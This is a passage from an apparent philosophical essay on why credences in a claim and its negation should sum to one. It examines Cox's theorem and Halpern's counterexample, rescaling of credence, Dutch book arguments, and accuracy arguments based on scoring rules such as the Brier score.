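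A race with four runners supports this reply. Suppose the relative weights on their winning are 3, 2, 6 and 8. Credence that the first runner wins, given that one of the first two does, is 3/5. Credence that one of the first two wins, given that one of the first three does, is 5/11. Credence that one of the first three wins is 11/19. These are the three values that never occur together in Halpern's system. Someone who used F, his rule for "and", on the race would have credence 3/19 or (3 − δ)/19 that the first runner wins, depending on the order of the calculation. Halpern's credences are therefore consistent only if the person never applies F to a problem like this one.

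Van Horn adds that a finite set of claims does not imply a finite set of credences, because a person's information can vary. *The Inference Framework* (2022) makes the similar point that credences in a finite set of claims need not fill the scale on which we measure them. Caticha argues in *Quantifying Rational Belief* (2009) that people with different information can assign different values to the same claim, so if they are all to reason by the same rules, those rules must work for every value.

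Snow's defence starts from objective probabilities. We often adopt a credence from the world or from a model of it, and we cannot tell in advance what its value will be. An isotope's half-life, for instance, could turn out to have any value in a continuous range, and our credence that a given atom will decay within the hour should depend on it. This also answers the objection that people cannot feel infinitely fine differences in confidence, because they can take the number from the measurement.

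Van Horn adapts another of Snow's examples, in which we know only that a point lies on the edge of a right-angled triangle of known width and height. Credence that it lies on the vertical side should rise smoothly as the triangle gets taller relative to its width. Van Horn says this credence should approach certainty, but that seems to be a mistake. In a tall, thin triangle the sloping side is nearly as long as the vertical one, so credence should approach one half. The example still works, because the credences in the claim and its negation together cover the whole scale.

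Stefan Arnborg and Gunnar Sjödin replaced universality with refinability, the assumption that we can split a case into finer cases without changing the credences we already have. For example, the first case in Halpern's second group, which has weight 5, can be split by some irrelevant matter into parts with weights 3 and 2. The group's weights are then 3, 2, 6 and 8, as in the race, and the same contradiction appears. Halpern discusses a related idea, that we can always add the tosses of fair coins to a problem, and notes that Leonard Savage made the same sort of assumption in his theory of rational choice. Halpern objects that this forces people to have credences about events they never cared about, and that those credences must still satisfy all the premises.

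Halpern also proved a version of the theorem for a family of finite domains in which the same F and the same S apply throughout. In his first paper he thought this was perhaps the most reasonable way to rescue the result. This seems right, but the argument then depends on universality, which concerns more than how many values occur. It also requires the same rule for "and" and the same negation function to apply to rain, races and radioactive atoms. People who think that credence in ¬A depends on the kind of evidence behind A will reject this for the same reason that they reject the fixing claim.

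### Proofs from other premises

Several later proofs each replace the contested premises with something else. The shortest is in Dupré and Tipler (2009), *New Axioms for Rigorous Bayesian Probability*, which assumes neither continuity nor density. They extend credence to unknown numbers, such as tomorrow's temperature, and call the result a "plausible value", roughly a best estimate. Their main axiom, strong rescaling, is that if we multiply an unknown number by a and add b, we must do the same to its plausible value. For example, if my estimate is 20 degrees Celsius, it must also be 68 degrees Fahrenheit.

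A claim is treated as an unknown number that is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Then ¬A is the number 1 − A, and rescaling with a = −1 and b = 1 gives credence in ¬A as one minus credence in A. Dupré and Tipler also assume that the plausible value of x times B depends only on the plausible value of x given B. If that value is r, we can replace x with the constant r, and rescaling gives r times credence in B. When x is the claim A, this is the product rule, so Halpern's system cannot satisfy the axioms.

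Dupré and Tipler think the theorem ought to be trivial, and count it as an advantage that their proof is. But the complement rule is strong rescaling applied to claims. Someone with credence 0.6 in rain and 0.8 in no rain already denies that credences behave like estimates that obey strong rescaling, so the proof gives them no independent reason to change their mind.

Caticha replaces the negation function with a rule for "or". The philosopher John Norton had objected that unless we prejudge what belief is, a fixed dependence between credence in a claim and credence in its negation is "alien and arbitrary". For mutually exclusive claims A and B, Caticha assumes that some smooth function gives credence in "A or B" from the credences in A and B. Because "or" is associative, credences can be rescaled so that this function is addition. The product rule then follows from the equivalence of "A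 and (B or C)" and "(A and B) or (A and C)". The complement rule is the special case of addition in which the two claims are A and ¬A. Caticha still needs smoothness, which he defends much as Jaynes did.

This derives the negation function rather than eliminating it. "A or ¬A" always has the highest credence. If the rule for "or" is strictly increasing, only one credence in ¬A can combine with a given credence in A to produce that result, and a higher credence in A requires a lower one in ¬A, so the fixing claim and the falling claim both follow. Critics of the fixing claim will therefore reject the rule for "or" too. Sophia, with her irregular coin, gives belief 0 to heads, to tails and to edge. But she gives 1 to "heads or tails" and 0 to "heads or edge", so her beliefs in two outcomes do not determine her belief in their disjunction.

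Knuth and Skilling (2018), in *Foundations of Inference*, also begin with exclusive claims, without assuming negation, continuity or differentiability. They require combination to be associative and to preserve order. For example, if a home win is less credible than a draw, "a home win or an away win" must be less credible than "a draw or an away win". This is strict increase again, applied to "or", and it excludes the rule in possibility theory that gives "A or B" the larger of the two values. Similar conditions on independent problems and on chains of suppositions lead to the product rule. Knuth and Skilling avoid an infinite domain because each problem has finitely many basic cases, with no limit on their number. But like Van Horn, they want rules that work for arbitrary values, so their axioms must hold whatever values the cases have.

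Terenin and Draper keep the negation function but assume nothing about its shape. They replace density with the premise that a set of credences acceptable for an experiment must remain acceptable when we consider repeating it. This supplies the missing combinations of values, because three credences from a single roll of the dice can apply to three separate rolls. Their other new premise, sequential continuity, is that as a claim widens step by step towards a limit, credence in it rises towards credence in the limit. This also gives them additivity for infinitely many exclusive claims, which the usual forms of Cox's theorem do not provide. Grillo (2026), in *The universal logic of repeated experiments*, works out what repetition means for experiments that do not obey classical logic, such as those in quantum physics, in order to study Cox's approach there.

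Terenin and Draper say that they prove strict increase instead of assuming it, but their argument looks incomplete. They show only that credence in "A and B" must rise at some point as A widens. The minimum function also rises at some point, but it then stays level, so it isn't strictly increasing. Unless another of their premises excludes the minimum, they still have to assume strict increase.

Van Horn's later paper, *From Propositional Logic to Plausible Reasoning*, moves furthest from Cox. It does not assume that credences are numbers, or even that we can always compare them. Credence depends only on a claim and a premise, both of them formulas of propositional logic, and it must meet four requirements:

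1. Replacing the claim or the premise with an equivalent one changes nothing.
2. Introducing a new symbol as an abbreviation changes nothing.
3. Adding information about unrelated matters to the premise changes nothing.
4. If the premise guarantees that B is true whenever A is, but not the reverse, A is strictly less credible than B.

The fourth requirement serves the same purpose as strict increase. It rules out the credences that the minimum gave in the rain example, where rain and cancellation together were as credible as rain alone. An unlimited stock of symbols serves the same purpose as density.

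Van Horn proves that credence in a claim must then correspond to the fraction of cases in which the claim is true, where the cases are all the ways of making the basic claims true or false that fit the premise. If the premise is only that at least one of A and B is true, three cases remain and A is true in two of them, so credence in A is 2/3 and credence in ¬A is 1/3. The complement rule follows because exactly one of A and ¬A is true in every case.

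This is much more than Cox set out to prove, since it settles the credences themselves as well as the laws that connect them. Van Horn notes that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who spent years looking for a logical measure of probability, considered this one and rejected it. One awkward consequence is that if nothing in the premise connects the tosses of a coin, credence in heads on the next toss stays at ½ even after a hundred heads in a row. Van Horn's approach therefore requires us to write any such connection into the premise, and he leaves open whether we can always express background knowledge this way.

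Van Horn's paper also describes a proof by Aubrey Clayton and Tom Waddington that stays closer to Cox. They derive the density of credences and the strict increase of the rule for "and" from assumptions that they find more intuitive. One is that credence stays the same when the basic claims are renamed consistently in both the claim and the premise. By Van Horn's count, they need eleven assumptions in all.

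## Is the total of one a fact about belief or a choice of scale?

Cox's derivation relies on a premise about "and" and on a wide range of credences, and Halpern's counterexample shows that the derivation can fail without that range. But a well-behaved negation function is enough to derive the complement rule alone, provided that we may change the scale on which we measure credence.

### A rescaling that ignores "and"

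Suppose that credences run from 0 to 1, and that the negation function S is continuous, strictly decreasing and its own inverse, with S(0) = 1 and S(1) = 0. Replace every credence x by

f(x) = (x + 1 − S(x))/2.

This is a rescaling, because S(x) falls as x rises, so f(x) rises. It also leaves 0 and 1 where they were. The complement rule then follows in two lines:

f(S(x)) = (S(x) + 1 − S(S(x)))/2 = (S(x) + 1 − x)/2, since S is its own inverse;

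f(x) + f(S(x)) = (x + 1 − S(x) + S(x) + 1 − x)/2 = 1.

The formula is less arbitrary than it looks, because it is built from x − S(x), the amount by which credence in a claim exceeds credence in its negation. Swapping the claim and its negation reverses the sign of this amount, so the two amounts sum to zero. Adding one to each amount and halving each result makes the total one.

The proof deals with one claim and its negation at a time, so it does not require three claims with particular credences. Halpern's counterexample therefore does not affect it, and it works for a finite set of claims. Continuity only ensures that the new credences leave no gaps. The proof also covers the person with the negation function (1 − x)/(1 + x), who got two different credences for one proposition. Rescaling changes their credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.25 in no rain to 0.675 and 0.325, which sum to one, but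 their two calculations still conflict.

The general result comes from fuzzy logic, which gives claims degrees of truth between 0 and 1, so that "Anna is tall" might be 0.7 true. Trillas proved it in *Sobre funciones de negación en la teoría de conjuntos difusos* (1979). As Bedregal states it in *On Fuzzy Negations and Automorphisms*, a function is a "strong negation" if and only if some rescaling turns it into 1 − x. *Sobre conectivos logicos no distributivos para la teoria de los conjuntos borrosos* (Alsina, Trillas and Valverde, 1980) defines strong negations by the same conditions we imposed on S and cites the 1979 paper. Trillas is therefore the right source for the mathematics, though his subject was vagueness, not belief.

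The idea goes back at least to the nineteenth-century mathematician Charles Babbage. According to *On the history of the Ulam's Conjugacy* (2016), he studied functions that return the original input after a fixed number of applications, and claimed that all such functions are rescalings of one another. That claim is too strong, because the function that leaves every number unchanged also meets the condition, and rescaling it always gives the same function back. Requiring S to be decreasing rules out this exception.

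### Two scales with the same total

The person whose negation function is √(1 − x²) has credence 0.6 in rain and 0.8 in no rain. Cox's method squares these credences, while f averages each with one minus the other. The table compares the results.

| Claim | Original credence | Rescaled by f | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.36 |
| No rain | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.64 |
| Match cancelled, given rain | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.64 |
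| Rain, and match cancelled | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Rain, and match goes ahead | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.13 |

Credence in rain and credence in no rain sum to one in both of the last two columns, but the product rule holds only for the squares. On the scale that f produces, credence in rain times credence in cancellation given rain is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, whereas credence in both rain and cancellation is about 0.30. Additivity also fails on that scale, since the credences in rain with cancellation and rain without it add up to about 0.51, while credence in rain is 0.4.

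We can still reason about "and" on that scale by undoing f, multiplying, and applying f again. This is clumsy but loses no information.

The complement rule alone also allows many different scales. Bedregal describes every rescaling that leaves a given negation function unchanged. For 1 − x, we can take any curve that rises from 0 to ½ over the lower half of the scale and fill in the upper half by symmetry. For example, replacing x with 2x² up to ½ turns 0.4 into 0.32 and therefore 0.6 into 0.68. There are infinitely many such rescalings, and the only credences they all leave unchanged are 0, ½ and 1. Ramsey found these three easy to assign, but the complement rule doesn't help us assign the others.

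This also explains the match credences that obeyed the complement rule but violated additivity, with 0.2 for each of the three results and 0.8 for each pair. If we replace 0.2 with 1/3, 0.8 with 2/3 and the conditional credence of 0.25 with 1/2, every comparison stays the same and the credences become ordinary probabilities for three equally likely results. The credences in a result and its negation summed to one both before and after the change, so checking that total would not have exposed the violation of additivity.

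### Scales with other totals

If rescaling can make credences sum to one, it can also make them sum to something else. Lyle Zynda's *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief* (2000) does this with a scale from 1 to 10. Elliott's *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* adds another scale, which raises 10 to the power of the probability. The table shows the results for someone with probabilities of 0.8 for rain and 0.2 for no rain.

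| Scale | Rain | No rain | How the two combine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, p | 0.8 | 0.2 | They sum to 1 |
| Odds, p/(1 − p) | 4 | 1/4 | They multiply to 1 |
| Log-odds, in base 2 | 2 | −2 | They sum to 0 |
| Zynda's scale, 9p + 1 | 8.2 | 2.8 | They sum to 11 |
| Power scale, 10^p | about 6.3 | about 1.6 | They multiply to 10 |

Some of these scales are more convenient than probability for particular jobs. Suppose the barometer falls, and a fall is twice as likely if it is going to rain as if it is not. The odds on rain double, say from 4 to 8, and the log-odds (base 2) rise from 2 to 3. The same evidence would double the odds and add one to the log-odds whatever their starting values. The probability rises from 0.8 to 8/9, and the size of that change depends on where the person started.

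The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* compares credence with mass. A chunk of iron has an objective mass, but the number we give it depends on the unit, so the same chunk is 2 kilograms or 2,000 grams. Its chapter *Probabilism* says that the limits of 0 and 1 look like "a convention of representation", and that we could have used −100 and +100 instead. On that scale, credence in a claim and credence in its negation would sum to zero.

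### What a change of scale cannot alter

Rescaling preserves every comparison, so it cannot remove every failure to sum to one. The person described earlier was more confident of a draw than of a home win, and also more confident of no draw than of no home win. If credences in a claim and its negation summed to one on some scale, this person would have to be less confident of no draw than of no home win, so no such scale exists. Rescaling cannot fix Sophia's beliefs about her irregular coin either. Heads and edge have the same value, so their negations would also need to have the same value. They have different values, and no rescaling can make two different values equal.

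Conversely, if the falling claim holds and ¬¬A is the same proposition as A, we can use the function f to construct a scale on which credences in A and ¬A sum to one. Apart from the choice of one as the total, the complement rule is therefore equivalent to the falling claim. The falling claim is a real constraint on belief. People who reject the fixing claim also reject the falling claim, and changing the scale will not settle that disagreement.

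The total must also be the same for every claim. Fiorillo, Choi and Gómez-Ramírez (2025), in *Axioms for the Measure of Evidence*, define the probability of A as the evidence for A divided by the evidence for "A or ¬A". Suppose we give each possible case one unit of evidence. For a card from a full deck, an ace gets 4 units and its negation 48, for a total of 52. For a roll of a die, a six gets 1 and its negation 5, for a total of 6. We cannot tell from these units whether an ace is more credible than a six, but dividing by the totals gives 1/13 and 1/6, which we can compare. So the number one is arbitrary, but we need a common total to compare credences across subjects.

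Additivity is a further requirement, and rescaling cannot make all credences meet it. Someone could be more confident that the first of four runners will win than that the second will, but more confident that the second or third will win than that the first or third will. This is compatible with the falling claim. But on an additive scale, adding the third runner's credence to both sides would preserve the original order, so this person's credences are not additive on any scale. *Reconstruction of finite Quasi-Probability and Probability from Principles* (Surace, 2026) similarly separates additivity from the total. Its principles first yield values that can be rescaled to be additive, and the total of one enters only at a later step.

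### Zynda's argument

A person's choices may not reveal the true scale of their credences. Representation theorems in decision theory show that if a person's preferences meet certain conditions, we can describe the person as having probabilities for credences and choosing whatever has the highest expected utility, where utility is a number for how much they value an outcome. That we can describe the person this way doesn't by itself show that their credences obey the laws of probability, and so the complement rule.

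Zynda objected that the same preferences also fit credences that violate the laws of probability, unless we assume the expected utility formula. Suppose a person with probability 0.8 for rain can choose between a gamble worth 10 if it rains and nothing otherwise, and a prize worth 7.5 for certain. By the usual formula, the gamble is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, so they choose it. Now give them credences of 8.2 and 2.8 on Zynda's scale, with 10 for certainty, and a new formula. For each case, we multiply the credence by the utility and subtract the utility, then add the results. The gamble gets (8.2 × 10 − 10) + (2.8 × 0 − 0) = 72, and the prize gets 10 × 7.5 − 7.5 = 67.5. Every option gets nine times its usual value, so both descriptions fit the same choices.

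If both descriptions are equally good, it seems that only what they share can be real. Zynda thought this approach would turn degree of belief into "a purely ordinal notion", which only ranks claims as more or less strongly believed.

As Elliott recounts, Alan Hájek replied in 2008 that probabilism is by definition the view that credences obey Kolmogorov's axioms, and a non-additive function does not obey them. Elliott finds this a non sequitur, because credences are states of a person, not functions, and one state can have several numerical representations, some of which may satisfy the axioms even if others violate them. This seems right to me only in the sense that it seems right about length, where a measurement in inches does not refute one in metres.

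### Does expected value single out a scale?

The usual formula multiplies each credence by a utility and adds the results. With the numbers from Zynda's scale, the gamble is worth 82. The prize is worth 10 × 7.5 = 75 if we treat it as one certain case. If we instead treat it as 7.5 if it rains and 7.5 if it does not, it is worth 8.2 × 7.5 + 2.8 × 7.5 = 82.5. Which option is better therefore depends on whether we mention the weather when we describe the prize.

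Only additive credences give a bet the same value however we divide up the outcomes. The scale that f produces therefore fails too, even though credences in a claim and its negation sum to one on it. On that scale, a ticket that pays 1 if it rains is worth 0.4, but about 0.51 if we count rain with cancellation and rain without it separately. With the squared credences, it is worth 0.36 either way. Expected value supports the same scale as the product rule.

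The order of the options does not quite fix the total at one. If we multiply every probability by ten, the gamble is worth 80 instead of 8 and the prize 75 instead of 7.5, but the order never changes. Elliott points out that if the formula and the utilities are held fixed, the probabilities can in general be changed only by multiplying them all by a positive constant, as when we convert metres to inches. We choose the constant that gives a guaranteed prize of 7.5 a value of 7.5, which makes the total one.

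A defender of convention can answer that the formula is also a choice. Elliott agrees, and again uses length as an example. We normally add the lengths of two rods laid end to end, but we could record each length x as 10^x and multiply. Laws involving length, such as Hooke's law for springs, would then need a new form but would describe the same springs. Likewise, Zynda's scale with Zynda's formula describes the same beliefs as probability with the usual formula, but the scale and the formula have to change together.

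Elliott denies that two descriptions of a person are equivalent whenever they imply the same preferences. In rank-dependent utility theory, people have an attitude to risk as well as credences and utilities. Suppose someone has credence 0.9 in rain and 0.4 in no rain, but their caution reduces these to 0.8 and 0.2 when they choose. They bet on the weather exactly as someone with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 does. If caution is a separate part of their psychology, which could have been different while their credences stayed the same, the total of 1.3 is a fact about their beliefs and not a choice of scale.

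Whether the total of one is a fact about belief depends on what credences are. If they only summarise preferences, the cautious person and the ordinary one do not differ. If they are states that help to cause preferences, as Elliott holds, the two do differ, though their bets on the weather will not reveal it. Elliott's *Qualitative grounds of quantitative probability* notes that theorems about expected utility do not guarantee that the probabilities measure confidence. This matters for remarks such as "I'm twice as confident of rain as of a home win". Probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4 fit the remark, but on Zynda's scale they become 8.2 and 4.6, and the first is no longer twice the second.

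Someone with credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.8 in no rain is only using an unusual scale if they square the numbers before using them as weights. It is a mistake to put the numbers straight into the expected value formula, or into a scoring rule, which measures how accurate credences are and normally assumes the usual scale. With the expected value formula, they would value a ticket worth 10 if it rains at 6, and a ticket worth 10 if it does not at 8. They would then value the pair at 14, although it is worth exactly 10 whatever the weather.

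## What does a person lose by breaking the rule?

Two well-known arguments for the complement rule start from the losses that can come from breaking it. The first concerns lost money, as when someone overpays for a pair of tickets, and the second concerns error. Neither assumes that credence in a claim fixes credence in its negation, so unlike Cox's argument, they are also addressed to people who deny this.

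### Two tickets, one prize

Suppose one ticket pays $1 if it rains tomorrow and another pays $1 if it does not. The Dutch book argument assumes that a person will buy or sell the ticket on a claim at a price equal to their credence in it. Someone with credence 0.6 in both claims will buy both tickets for $1.20. Exactly one ticket pays, so they get back $1 and lose $0.20 whatever the weather. Someone with credence 0.4 in both claims will sell both tickets for $0.80 and then pay out $1, so they also lose $0.20. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book.

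Any total other than one leads to a sure loss. Let x be the person's credence in rain and y their credence in no rain. If x + y is more than 1, they buy both tickets and lose x + y − 1. If x + y is less than 1, they sell both and lose 1 − x − y. The sure loss is therefore the difference between their total and one.

The converse matters too, because a sure loss would be no criticism if everyone were open to one. Suppose x + y = 1, and the person buys a tickets on rain and b tickets on no rain, where a negative number stands for tickets sold. Since y = 1 − x, their net result is

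a(1 − x) − by = (a − b)(1 − x), if it rains;

b(1 − y) − ax = −(a − b)x, if it does not.

If the result is a loss in one kind of weather, it is a gain or zero in the other.

The converse covers only bets on a claim and its negation. The person with credence 0.2 in each of three match results and 0.8 in each pair obeys the complement rule for every claim, but they will sell the three single tickets for 0.60 and pay out 1 whatever the result. To avoid a sure loss from any such set of bets, their credences must also be additive. If they obey all the laws of probability, each bet at their prices has an expected value of zero by their own credences, and so does any set of these bets. A set that lost money in every case would have a negative expected value.

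Ramsey remarked that a cunning bettor could exploit anyone who broke his laws. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* traces the argument to this remark, but notes that he made it only in passing and that philosophers still dispute what he meant to show. Bruno de Finetti developed the argument independently in the 1930s.

### What the bets take for granted

Alan Hájek pointed out that anyone open to a sure loss is also open to a sure gain, because we can reverse every bet. The person with credence 0.6 in both claims will also sell both tickets for 0.60 each. They then collect 1.20, pay out 1 and gain 0.20 whatever the weather. If the possible loss counts against these credences, the possible gain seems to count in their favour.

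Hájek's own answer is to include bets that a person considers better than fair. Someone with credences 0.6 and 0.4 will buy the two tickets for 0.55 and 0.35. They pay 0.90, get back 1 and gain 0.10 for certain. So people who obey the rule can also get a sure gain, but only people who break it will accept a sure loss. This seems to me to restore the asymmetry that the argument needs.

A more serious difficulty is that the argument assumes prices add across bets. Suppose the person with credence 0.6 in both claims has already bought the rain ticket. Buying the second ticket as well would guarantee them a payout of 1. If they value a guaranteed 1 at 1 and the rain ticket at 0.6, the second ticket adds only 0.4 to what they have, so they can refuse to pay 0.6 for it. They then avoid the sure loss without changing either credence.

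The argument depends on the assumption that prices add, so their refusal need not be an evasion, even though the stakes are small and nothing about the weather has changed. If each credence is the value of a ticket, the values of tickets add, and the pair is worth 1, then x + y = 1 without anyone placing a bet. Someone who doubts that credences add can doubt that these values add for the same reason. Richard Jeffrey thought it as obvious as logic that estimates add. Joyce similarly objects in *Accuracy and Coherence* (2009) that this will not persuade anyone who doubts the laws of probability.

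Ramsey's remark suggests a better reading, on which the loss is only a symptom of inconsistent valuation. He wrote that if someone broke the laws of probability (was incoherent), their choices would depend on the precise form in which we offered them the options, which he called absurd. The two tickets together guarantee 1, yet our bettor will pay 1.20 for them one at a time and only 1 for the certain prize. Joyce reports that Colin Howson, Peter Urbach and David Christensen also argue that incoherence leads to inconsistent value judgments. This version does not depend on there being a bookmaker, or on the person failing to see the trap. It still has to assume that if 0.6 is a fair price for each ticket, 1.20 is a fair price for both.

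The argument also assumes that a person's prices reveal their credences. Ramsey thought betting was a fundamentally sound way to measure belief, but inexact for several reasons. An extra pound is worth less to someone who already has many. People may enjoy or dislike the excitement of gambling. If we make the stakes tiny to avoid the first problem, people may not bother to bet. The offer of a bet may also change the opinion we wanted to measure. Ramsey therefore replaced money with a scale of value built from a person's preferences.

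Because people don't always bet at prices that match their credences, their bets can be faulty when their beliefs are not, and vice versa. A cautious person whose credences in rain and no rain total 1.3 may bet like someone who obeys the rule, so nobody can guarantee them a loss. Someone with credences of 0.6 and 0.4 who loves gambling may pay 0.70 and 0.50 for tickets that each pay 1 if they win, and so lose 0.20 for certain, with nothing wrong in their beliefs. A person can also avoid a certain loss by setting a lower price for buying than for selling, which is how theories of imprecise credence avoid the argument. And the loss is certain only if exactly one ticket must pay, which some non-classical logicians deny.

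### Closer to the truth whatever happens

De Finetti later gave an argument that replaces prices with penalties. *The Bayesian Approach to Statistics* (Lindley, 1980) describes it using a scientist who must state a number x for an uncertain event. The scientist receives a penalty of (1 − x)² if the event happens and x² if it does not, and the penalties for different events add up. De Finetti assumes only that the scientist will not state a set of numbers if some other set would certainly have a lower total penalty. He proved that the numbers must then be probabilities.

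The total of these squared errors is the Brier score, which meteorologists have used to assess forecasts since 1950. In *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism*, Joyce (1998) turned de Finetti's idea into an argument about belief itself. He holds that credences are better the closer they are to the truth, where the ideal credence is 1 in a true claim and 0 in a false one. On this view, someone's credences are defective if another set would be closer to the truth in every possible case, even if nobody ever collects a penalty.

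With credences x in rain and y in no rain, the Brier score is (1 − x)² + y² if it rains and x² + (1 − y)² if it does not. Write e for x + y − 1, the amount by which the total exceeds one, and take e/2 away from each credence. (If e is negative, this raises them.) The new credences sum to one, and both lie between 0 and 1. If it rains, their score is

(1 − x + e/2)² + (y − e/2)² = (1 − x)² + y² + e(1 − x − y) + e²/2 = (1 − x)² + y² − e²/2.

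If it stays dry, the calculation is the same with x and y exchanged. So the new credences improve the score by (x + y − 1)²/2 whichever claim is true. The table shows two examples.

| Credence in rain | Credence in no rain | Score if it rains | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.405 | 0.605 |

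The second row improves on the first by 0.02, and the fourth improves on the third by 0.245. The sure loss is the absolute value of e, so the improvement is always half the square of what the person would lose to a bookmaker. *Dominating countably many forecasts* (2014) cites a proof that the two arguments agree for a large class of scoring rules, in that the forecasts that avoid a sure loss are the same as those that no rival beats in this way.

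The result can be shown on a square, with credence in rain along the bottom and credence in no rain up the side. If it rains, the ideal credences are at the corner (1, 0), and if it does not, they are at (0, 1). The pairs that obey the complement rule form the straight line between these corners, and the Brier score is the squared distance from a person's point to the true corner. The shortest path to the line from a point off it meets the line at a right angle. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance from the point to either corner is therefore the squared length of this path plus a squared distance along the line. Moving to the end of the path removes the first part, which lowers the Brier score whether or not it rains. Lindley (1990) called de Finetti's proof the simplest derivation of the rules of probability, since it needs only elementary Euclidean geometry.

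The nearest point on the line gives rain a credence of (x + 1 − y)/2, the average of x and 1 − y. Someone with credences of 0.2 in rain and 0.1 in no rain in effect holds two opinions about rain, 0.2 and 0.9. Averaging them gives credences of 0.55 in rain and 0.45 in no rain, which is sure to reduce the person's total squared error. The rescaling f uses the same formula, but f changed only the scale, whereas moving to the nearest point replaces one belief with a more accurate one.

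Points on the line cannot be improved in the same way. For someone with credences x and 1 − x, take the average of the two possible scores, with weight x on the rainy case and 1 − x on the dry one. Any other pair of credences has a higher average, so it must do worse in at least one case. This matters because choosing an option that another is sure to beat is not always a fault. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Probabilism* (2011) describes a game of Richard Pettigrew's in which the player picks a whole number, and every number is sure to win less than the next one up. No number is best, so it is hard to blame a player for picking one that can be beaten. The complement rule does not raise this problem, because no other credences are sure to beat the better ones on the line.

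### Which measure of error?

The proof depends on squaring the errors, as the Brier score does. Joyce's 1998 paper instead lists conditions that any reasonable measure of inaccuracy should meet and proves that, under all such measures, every incoherent set of credences is beaten by a coherent one. (Credences are coherent if they obey the laws of probability.) In 2002 Patrick Maher objected to these conditions, particularly the requirement that the average of two equally inaccurate sets of credences be strictly more accurate than either. Joyce's reason for it was that if a change in belief does not improve accuracy, a bigger change in the same direction should not either. Maher replied that this reasoning shows only that the average must be no less accurate, and that the theorem is false if we assume no more than that.

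The absolute-error score, which adds up the errors without squaring them, meets the weaker condition but not the stronger one. With credence x in rain and y in no rain, the total error is 1 − x + y if it rains and 1 + x − y if it does not. These sum to 2, so any change that lowers one raises the other by the same amount, and no pair of credences is sure to beat another. For example, equal credences in the two claims, whether 0, 0.5, 0.6 or 1, have a total error of 1 in either case.

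Maher thought adding up the errors was a natural way to measure inaccuracy, and noted that we do this when we average a student's marks. Joyce replied in 2009 that it is unsuitable in other settings, such as archery. An arrow that lands 9 inches below the bull's-eye and 2 inches to the right has a total error of 11, and one that lands 6 inches below and 6 to the right has a total error of 12, but the second arrow is closer to the centre. (Joyce puts the second arrow 6 inches from the centre along a diagonal, which seems to be a slip, because an arrow there would be better on both measures.) We use round targets because an error in one direction is no worse than an equal error in another.

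The absolute-error score gives less plausible results when there are more than two claims. If exactly one of three equally likely outcomes will happen, a person with credence 1/3 in each has a total error of 2/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 4/3. Someone with credence 0 in all three has a total error of only 1, although they are certain that none of the outcomes will happen. It is hard to accept that the second person's beliefs are sure to be better. But this objection needs at least three claims. With a single claim and its negation, the score merely fails to distinguish people who obey the complement rule from people who break it.

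#### The case for strictly proper scores

Most defenders of the accuracy argument now require a score to be strictly proper, meaning that anyone with a probability p for a claim expects a lower penalty from reporting p than from reporting any other number. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) illustrates this with a probability of 0.6. Under the Brier score, reporting 0.6 gives an expected penalty of 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24, and reporting 0.65 raises it to 0.2425. Under the absolute-error score, reporting 0.65 instead of 0.6 lowers the expected penalty from 0.48 to 0.47, so that score encourages exaggeration.

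Joyce, who is concerned with beliefs rather than reports, objects that an improper score makes people's credences undermine themselves. Under the absolute-error score, for example, someone with credence 0.7 in rain would expect to be more accurate if they were certain of rain. Joyce compares this with saying "It's raining, but I don't believe it". The absolute-error score would put almost everyone in this position. Someone who thinks a die is fair has credence 5/6, for each face, that it will not come up. They would expect to be more accurate if they were certain of all six claims, which cannot all be true.

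Suppose a score is strictly proper and continuous, and the total penalty is the sum of the penalties for separate claims. Predd and colleagues prove that for any incoherent set of credences, some coherent set then scores better in every possible case, and that no other set does as well as a coherent set in every case. The proof has the same structure as the one above. They show that each such score is, apart from a constant, a generalised squared distance from the truth. The coherent credences are the mixtures of the possible truths, as the points on the line are mixtures of its two ends. An inequality takes the place of Pythagoras's theorem and shows that moving from an incoherent set to the nearest coherent set shortens the distance to every possible truth. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) gives conditions under which there is exactly one nearest set.

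The logarithmic score is also strictly proper. Its penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the credence if the claim is true, and minus the natural logarithm of one minus the credence if it is false. Someone with credence 0.6 in both a claim and its negation gets a total penalty of −ln(0.6 × 0.4), or about 1.43, whichever is true. With credence 0.5 in both, the total falls to −ln(0.5 × 0.5), or about 1.39.

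The worry about adding prices still partly applies to these proofs, because Predd and colleagues add the penalties for separate claims. But it is less serious here, because *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) proves the same kind of result under much weaker conditions than additivity.

The argument may also be circular. The expected penalty weights the case in which the claim is false by 1 − p, which assumes the complement rule. Someone with credence 0.6 in both the claim and its negation has no obvious expected penalty, and may wonder why that weight should be 0.4. A defender can reply that the definition applies the rule only to people who already follow it. It requires only that a coherent person not expect to do better with other credences, and someone who breaks the rule can accept that.

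Joyce's 2009 paper goes further by not assuming strict propriety. It mainly assumes that a score is unreasonable if some rival does at least as well as a coherent set of credences in every case. The printed version also required the rival to do better in some case, but Joyce removed that requirement in a note added to the paper. The correction matters because, under the absolute-error score, credences of 0.6 in both claims do exactly as well as 0.5 in both, so only the corrected version excludes that score for a single claim and its negation. Joyce also assumes that penalties are finite and continuous, and that moving credences closer to the truth always lowers the penalty.

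For a single pair, the theorem then has a short proof. Suppose x + y is more than 1, and consider the stretch of the line from (x, 1 − x) to (1 − y, y). The first endpoint beats (x, y) if it rains, because it has the same credence in rain and a lower one in no rain. The second beats (x, y) if it stays dry, because it has the same credence in no rain and a lower one in rain. By Joyce's main assumption, every point in between beats (x, y) in at least one of the two cases. Because penalties change continuously, the points that beat (x, y) in the rain must overlap with those that beat it in the dry, so some point beats it in both cases. If x + y is less than 1, the same proof works with the two cases exchanged.

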